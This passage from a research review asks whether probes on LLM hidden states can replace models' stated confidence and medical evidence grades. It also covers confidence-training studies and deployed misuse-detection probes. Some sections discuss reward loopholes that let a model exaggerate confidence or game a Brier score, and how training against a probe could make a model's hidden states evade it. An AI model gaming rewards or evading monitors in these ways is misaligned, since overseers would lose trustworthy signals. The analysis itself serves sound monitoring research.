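Some rewards that involve confidence encourage the model to exaggerate. Suppose the model states a confidence of $q$ and receives a reward of $q$ when it is right and $1-q$ when it is wrong. With a 70% chance of being right, its expected reward is 0.58 for stating 70% but 0.70 for stating 100%. One of Leng and colleagues' repairs has a similar weakness. It raises the reward in proportion to the stated confidence when the answer scores above a running average, and lowers it in the same way when the answer scores below, so the best stated confidence for any given answer is either the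 maximum or the minimum. Even so, their repairs gave lower calibration error than standard preference training.

The Brier reward has a loophole if developers use it alone. A model could give an answer that is certain to be wrong, state 0% and collect the full reward. Adding one point for a right answer removes the loophole. The expected reward for an honest model, after dropping the constant 1, becomes

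$$p - p(1-p) = p^2$$

This is highest for the answer most likely to be right, so the model has an incentive to choose that answer and to be honest about it.

The same method extends to an expert scale. For GRADE, the model could state the probability that reviewers would rate a claim at least "low", at least "moderate" and "high". The sum of the three Brier scores would penalise a forecast more for being three levels out than for being one out. Scoring only whether the grade is right rewards a model with little information for always giving the most common grade.

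A scoring rule can't supply information that the model lacks. If a model can't distinguish between claims at all, it scores best by giving every claim the same probabilities, equal to the overall share of each grade, which doesn't help anyone decide which claims to check.

### Training models to state their confidence

In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) published a plan and success criteria before trying to teach Gemma 3 4B to state useful confidence. Before this training, the model gave close to maximum confidence for 97.7% of trivia questions. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, compared with 0.701 for a measure based on token probabilities and 0.805 for the main probe on its hidden states.

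Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 other trivia questions and turned the number of right answers into a target confidence, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. The training used LoRA, which leaves the network's original weights fixed and trains small additions to them. As planned, Cacioli kept only the 1,107 questions whose most common answer was right, to avoid training the model on wrong answers. Nearly all of those had a target of 95%, so the model learned to state high confidence whatever the question.

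After this failure, Cacioli restored the other 893 questions and trained the model again. As a control, Cacioli shuffled the targets between questions, so the training examples kept the same format but their numbers carried no information.

| Version of Gemma 3 4B | AUROC of stated confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.554 | 57.2% |
| Trained on the filtered questions, as planned | 0.509 | 49.6% |
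| Trained on all 2,000 questions | 0.774 | 49.7% |
| Trained with shuffled targets | 0.501 | – |

The second attempt closed most of the gap between the original stated confidence and the probe. The control shows that practice with the format was not enough. But the trained model gave different and less accurate answers, so the probe's 0.805 and the trained model's 0.774 were measured on different sets of right and wrong answers. Cacioli also had not planned this version in advance, and ran it on one model with one random seed.

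The trained model almost always stated a confidence of either 5% or 95%. Its answers were right 22.3% of the time when it stated 5% and 77.1% of the time when it stated 95%, so these confidence levels were still too extreme, though easy to correct.

Setting the targets meant counting right answers, which requires an answer key, although Cacioli describes the targets as coming from the model's own consistency rather than an outside source. The training therefore gave the model the same kind of labelled information that a probe gets. This makes the comparison with the probe fairer but weakens the idea that the model was simply learning to report its own uncertainty.

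*Direct Confidence Alignment* (Zhang, Mayowa and colleagues, 2025) trained models without answer keys. It replaced the percentage stated in a model's response with the probability of its answer token, then trained the model to prefer the edited version. The table shows averages over four datasets, with the difference between stated and token confidence in percentage points.

| Model | Rank correlation, before | Rank correlation, after | Average difference, before | Average difference, after |
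|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.34 | 0.42 | 9.9 | 5.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.19 | 0.13 | 23.0 | 48.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.28 | 0.23 | 38.7 | 44.0 |

The method helped only Gemma, whose stated and token confidence were already mostly between 90% and 100%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that training may have partly reinforced that pattern. Even if the method had worked on other models, its value would have been limited, because token probabilities in tuned models are themselves overconfident.

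Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, first trained a model to predict how often its sampled answers would agree with its main answer, using more than 560,000 questions and no answer key. They then trained it on 1,000 questions labelled with how often its answers were right. With Qwen2.5-7B, the resulting confidence had an average AUROC of 0.844, compared with 0.862 after training with labels for all the questions. Training on the 1,000 labelled questions alone gave 0.734, and the untrained model's written confidence, with ten examples in the prompt, gave 0.689.

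But an extra linear layer computes this confidence from the final hidden state of the question, so the method is closer to a probe on a modified network than to a better verbal report. With this method, 1,000 labels can be enough to turn a signal of consistency into a good prediction of accuracy.

*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* also trains a separate predictor. One probe reads the hidden states after the model has answered, and a second learns to predict the first probe's output from the hidden states before the answer. On factual questions, this raised the AUROC of confidence before answering from 0.696 to 0.731, compared with 0.756 for the first probe. The second probe beat an ordinary one with as few as 25 examples, but the first probe had been trained on the full set of labels. The second probe worked on new datasets of the same kind, but much less well across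 domains, such as from factual questions to mathematics.

Training on probe targets can change the written report, as it did in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*. Cacioli cites ConfTuner, which fine-tunes models with a version of the Brier score. Training for calibration may still leave a gap in ranking, as in Sarfati and colleagues' mathematics test.

### What closing the gap would show

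If a few labelled examples are enough to close a reporting gap, the model probably had the relevant information but lacked the mapping from it to the scale. That fits a missing skill better than concealment. For instance, four solved examples removed nearly all of the bias towards YES in Villuri and colleagues' small model. The regression that corrected the fluency scores also used only the judges' output probabilities as input, although it was trained on 1,280 expert ratings.

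When a model is trained on hundreds or thousands of labels, success is harder to interpret because the model may be learning to make the judgment as well as to report it. A control trained on shuffled labels can show that the content of the labels mattered, but not whether the model had the information before training.

A small amount of training might also remove a habit of misreporting, so quick success doesn't rule out pressure from preference training as a cause of the gap. Testing the model on scales that were not in the training data would help distinguish the explanations. Reports should improve on those scales if training removed a general habit, but should improve mostly on the trained scale if the model learned only how to map to that scale. Cacioli's model improved much less on MMLU, where the AUROC of its stated confidence rose from 0.535 to 0.616. This suggests that it learned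 a specific skill, although MMLU also has a different question format.

The explanations predict different results, so an experiment could separate them. Doing this properly would require matched base and tuned versions of a model, graded cases from one expert scale, several answer formats and a probe for each version.

| Explanation | Base model | Tuned model | After training on one scale's grades |
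|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure to misreport | small gap | larger gap | reports improve on other scales too |
| Missing skill | large gap | similar gap | reports improve mainly on that scale |
| Output format | gap in some formats | gap in some formats | reports improve mainly in the trained format |

Much of the material for this experiment already exists. Haldar and colleagues probed a tuned Gemma 3 model of about 27 billion parameters on SummEval's expert ratings, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used both the base and tuned versions of Gemma 3 27B. Researchers could run both versions on the same summaries and include the same solved examples in each prompt, because base models don't reliably follow instructions alone. They should fit a new probe to each version. If the tuned model's reported scores and its probe both agreed less well with the experts than the base model's did, tuning would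 have made the judgment itself harder to recover.

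## Could probe readings replace verbal reports?

Instead of training a model to state better grades, a developer could show people a probe's readings. Tayebi Arasteh recommends something close to this for medical evidence, with the probe providing a check that takes little compute before a clinician relies on the model's confident wording. The evidence so far supports using probes to choose cases for people to check, provided that simpler methods do worse, but it does not yet support replacing the model's stated grade on an expert scale with a probe's reading.

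### The proposal at its best

If a model summarises the research on a treatment in ten claims, the software could print a probe reading beside each one, such as an 85% chance that the evidence is weak. Or it could send the most doubtful claims to a clinician without showing the readings. The second version is less demanding, because the probe only has to rank the claims and the clinician makes the decision. Both versions need little extra computation, because the probe uses hidden states that the model computes anyway and does not search for studies.

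Tayebi Arasteh's flag for weakly supported claims had a median AUROC of 69.2. To estimate roughly how much it would help, we can assume that its scores for weak and strong claims follow bell curves of equal width, and that a clinician checks the highest-scoring fifth of claims. If 73% of claims are weak, about 89% of the checked claims would be weak, but the clinician would catch only 24% of all weak claims, compared with 20% from checking a random fifth. The flag would help more if 30% of claims were weak. About 52% of the checked claims would then be weak, and the clinician would catch 35% of all weak claims.

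These figures describe the ranking but do not measure its effect on care. Tayebi Arasteh did not test the flag with clinicians and leaves that to future trials.

### What a probe needs

Running a probe requires access to the model's hidden states. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that this restricts most such methods to open-weight models, although many of the most powerful models are proprietary. A hospital that uses a commercial model through its public interface would need the developer to run the probe.

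Software is a smaller obstacle. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents an open-source library for reading activations inside the systems that serve live users. Most other tools are for offline research and don't run in those systems, according to the paper. The library can run a probe before each new token, so that the probe can stop an answer, or in parallel, so that the user doesn't have to wait.

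The probe also needs labelled cases on the exact scale that people will use. The performance of Tayebi Arasteh's probes fell to chance on a grading system they had not been trained on. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes a similar need in security. Extending its probes from hacking to biological weapons would require suitable training data, clear policies and tests specific to that kind of harm.

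A probe's weights fit only one model, so the developer has to refit and retest the probe when the model changes. After a small update, the old probe would still produce readings, but the developer would need new labelled cases to tell whether they were wrong.

Finally, the probe is only worth using if it beats a text classifier and the model's own token probabilities. *Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) compared probes with token probabilities for detecting wrong answers to 500 trivia questions. The token probabilities did better in all five models with 410 million parameters or more. For Qwen2.5-7B, their AUROC was 0.752, compared with 0.671 for the probe.

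Roy and colleagues argue that probes are still useful because they can flag a question before the model writes anything. But at that point, the probe's AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B was only 0.630. Flagging a question early also helps little when the task is to grade an existing claim.

### When the share of weak claims changes

A probe's probability depends partly on how common weak claims were in its training data. Suppose a hospital takes a probe trained on a collection where 73% of claims were weak and uses it on guideline recommendations, of which only 30% are weak. If the probe gives a recommendation an 85% chance of being weak, that figure is too high.

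The correction uses odds, which are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. Let $p$ be the probe's reading, $\pi$ the share of weak claims in training and $\pi'$ the share in the new collection. The corrected probability $p'$ satisfies

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

The original reading of 0.85 corresponds to odds of 5.67. The odds of a weak claim were 2.70 in training and are 0.43 in the new collection, so the corrected odds are 5.67 × 0.43 / 2.70, or about 0.90. The probability that the recommendation is weak is therefore about 0.47, so it is slightly more likely to be well supported.

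| Probe reading, trained where 73% are weak | Corrected, 30% weak | Corrected, 10% weak |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.85 | 0.47 | 0.19 |
| 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.44 |

To use the formula, the hospital has to estimate the new share of weak claims, for example by asking experts to grade a random sample. If 30 of 100 sampled claims are weak, the true share could plausibly be between 21% and 39%, so the corrected reading could be between 0.36 and 0.57.

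The formula assumes that weak claims produce the same distribution of hidden states in the new collection as in the old one, and that strong claims do too. It also assumes that the original readings are calibrated, which Tayebi Arasteh's flags were not.

The correction doesn't change the order of the claims, so it can't help a probe that ranks them badly. Stated scores need the same correction if someone has calibrated them on a collection with a different share of weak claims.

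### Reasons a reader can check

An expert grade comes with reasons that a reader can check, but a probe reading of 0.85 does not. For example, a reader who disagrees with the "low" grade for swelling in the compression-stocking review can look up the trials and dispute the reviewers' reasons.

With enough labels, researchers could train a probe for each of the five weaknesses in evidence that GRADE covers. A high reading for imprecision would show the reader where to look, but it would not give the number of patients or the range of plausible effects. Orgad, Barez and colleagues similarly argue that radiologists need to know whether an AI-assisted diagnosis depends on clinically relevant features.

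A model can at least write reasons for its stated grade and answer questions about them. Those reasons may not be what produced the grade, but they can still be useful because a reader can check a statement such as "the trial had only 40 patients" against the paper.

### Translating activations into words

Some researchers try to get explanations from the hidden states by training a second language model to describe them. *Activation Oracles* (2025) puts activations from one model into placeholder positions in another model's prompt, followed by a question about them. In a natural language autoencoder, one model describes an activation in words and another tries to rebuild the activation from that description.

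These descriptions may add little to what the input text already shows. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested two earlier methods, LIT and Patchscopes, on questions such as which currency a country uses. LIT trains the second model to read the activations of all the input tokens, while Patchscopes inserts a single activation without training. For comparison, they gave the second model only the original text. The table shows average accuracy over six kinds of question.

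| What the second model receives | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Activations, LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Activations, Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |

Li and colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct the input text from the activations. Answering from the reconstruction worked about as well as LIT on most of the questions. When the second model encoded facts that the first did not, it often used them to make up answers. A description such as "this claim rests on small trials" could therefore reflect the second model's medical knowledge instead of the first model's judgment.

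The currency questions can't show whether activations contain anything extra, because the text and some general knowledge are enough to answer them. In a stricter test, researchers train a secret word into a model that never writes it, then ask an activation oracle to find the word. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) uses this test to compare five ways of estimating an oracle's confidence, since its answers don't come with a measure of it. Scoring every candidate word directly worked best when the researchers could list the candidates in advance. GRADE has only four levels, so the same method would work there, but like a probe, it would produce scores without reasons.

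Newer methods have similar problems. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that some explanations drew on the describing model's own processing instead of the monitored model's. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that natural language autoencoders make false claims about the input at a rate that further training doesn't reduce. The autoencoders' general themes are more reliable than their specific claims. This is a serious weakness for evidence grading, because the reasons for a grade are specific facts about trials.

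*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) proposes a partial fix. Its system reconstructs the source text from the activation, and a separate model answers questions about the reconstruction, which people can also inspect. The method recovered up to 17.1 percentage points more of the general meaning than the best alternative. But the reconstruction is less useful for checking a clinical claim, because the person checking it already has the original text.

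### Training against a probe

A probe can become less informative if developers train a model to get good readings from it. Suppose they reward a model whenever the probe rates its claims as well supported. The model could learn to make better-supported claims, or training could change its hidden states so that the probe no longer detected weak ones. The readings would improve in both cases, and developers would need new expert labels to tell which had happened.

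*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* proposes using probes during training to track harmful behaviour and possibly as a training signal. It describes the robustness of probes to evasion by models as an open question, particularly when developers optimise for probe scores. The same concern could arise without training on those scores, for example if a company repeatedly chose the model version with the best average reading.

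### Correcting the score or reading the studies

When the model's stated scores already rank the cases well, correcting them with labelled cases is the simplest alternative to a probe, because it doesn't require access to activations.

Another option is to give the model the studies themselves, so that it has the facts an expert would use. In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2026) tested this with MedEvidence, a set of 284 questions drawn from 100 Cochrane reviews. They gave 25 models the studies behind each conclusion and asked whether an outcome was higher, lower or no different with a treatment. The models could also answer that the effect was uncertain or the data insufficient.

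The best model, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers 62.4% of the time. Clinical experts working under time pressure did better but still scored below 75%. The models were most accurate when the reviewers had high certainty in the evidence, and least accurate when the right answer was that the effect was uncertain. These two patterns may have the same cause, because reviewers are more likely to call an effect uncertain when the evidence is weak.

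One question compared early and delayed HIV treatment in people at risk of an inflammatory complication. The reviewers called the effect uncertain because there were few events, the plausible range of effects was wide, and the outcome assessors knew who had received which treatment. A model answered that the risk was higher because one of the two studies had found a significant increase.

Polzak and colleagues also prompted the models to summarise each study's design and population and to grade its evidence. The models still did worse on weaker evidence. However, only 114 of the 329 studies had full text available, and an abstract often leaves out the details needed to judge bias. All 25 models also date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are a poor guide to what the best current models can do.

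More recent models still have trouble with some judgments about study methods. In *Agreement Between Large Language Models, Human Reviewers, and Authors* (2026), ChatGPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro checked whether rheumatology papers met a reporting checklist. Both agreed completely with the human reviewers on standard formatting items, but Gemini 3 Pro's agreement with the senior reviewer was worse than chance on the item about patients who dropped out of a study.

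OpenEvidence's EvidenceGrade is a commercial product that grades evidence from retrieved studies. As the company's founder described it in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence launches medical AI copilot feature that grades medical evidence*, the system first checks whether a question is suitable for grading. It then weighs the papers' study designs, consistency and precision, and how directly the evidence applies. Finally, it gives a grade from A to D, or U if it can't assign one.

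Clinicians can read the cited papers, but the letter grades are not the same as GRADE's four levels of certainty. For example, an A can be based on a strong recommendation in a current guideline, whereas GRADE rates the strength of a recommendation separately from the certainty of the evidence.

The description comes from the company and includes no accuracy figures, so the product's accuracy needs independent evidence. A fair test would compare its grades with those in new Cochrane reviews and keep those reviews out of its search results, so that it couldn't copy the experts' grades.

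### What developers use probes for

AI companies already run probes on deployed models, mainly to detect dangerous requests. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind developed to detect attempts to use Gemini for cyberattacks. In tests, a second language model checked only the prompts with middling probe scores, about 8% of the total. The combination made fewer errors than either the probe or the second model alone, though the margins of error were wide.

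Probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones until Kramár and colleagues changed the probes' design. To perform well across several kinds of input, the probes also needed more varied training data. The researchers' methods did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapted to the defences.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes classifiers that read the activations of its Sol and Terra models and can stop an unsafe answer while the model is writing it. In a later post about its Astra model, OpenAI lists detecting cyber abuse as one of the classifiers' purposes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) presents linear probes as a way to screen for harmful requests with almost no extra computation.

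Anthropic has used internal readings in pre-release audits. Its system card for Claude Mythos Preview covers emotion probes and measurements of whether the model recognised, without saying so, that it was being evaluated. This is closer to finding an unreported judgment, but Anthropic uses the readings to inform its own assessment, not to grade anything on an expert scale.

The main reason to use probes to detect misuse is their low cost. Running a second large model on every conversation could double a company's computing bill, while a probe adds almost nothing. The saving matters much less to a clinician grading ten claims, who can run a second model or look up the studies.

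The evidence flag is also too weak for Google DeepMind's two-step arrangement to save much work. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier, the calibrated probability that a claim is weak would be above 95% or below 5% for fewer than 1% of claims. If the system settled only those cases, nearly every claim would still need the second check.

### Uses the evidence supports now

Probe readings are easiest to justify in research, where an error in one reading does no direct harm because the conclusion depends on many cases. A probe can help show whether a judgment encoded in the hidden states is missing from the answer, as long as researchers compare its readings with the text, the output probabilities and a model trained on the same labels.

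Probe readings could also reasonably be used in audits. A developer could select the cases where the probe and the stated grade disagree most and ask experts to grade them again without seeing either. The experts would decide which was right, so the selected cases would only need to contain more mistakes than a random sample of the same size. The audit should still include random cases, because the probe and the model may make the same mistakes.

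The best method for flagging depends on the task. For Tayebi Arasteh's evidence grades, a text classifier would be simpler than a probe and about as good. In Zhan and colleagues' cancer study, the model's own output probability would also be simpler and about as good. The probes for GLM's forecasts are better candidates because they ranked right and wrong answers better than stated confidence did. In every case, the software should not present unflagged claims as safe. In the earlier example, where 73% of claims were weak, checking only the top fifth would miss about three quarters of the weak ones.

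Replacing stated scores with probe readings is most defensible when nobody needs reasons for individual scores, such as when researchers compare summarisers across hundreds of texts. On fluency, Haldar and colleagues' probes agreed with the experts about as well as one expert agreed with the others. Researchers who want to use the probes this way would first need to show that they still work on summaries from systems that were not in the probes' training data.

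Replacing verbal reports with probe readings for medical evidence and patient urgency would require a trial with clinicians. Some would see only the model's answer, and others would also see a probe reading, a text classifier's score or a grade based on retrieved studies. The trial should measure whether the clinicians' decisions improve, including on claims that the system wrongly rates as well supported.
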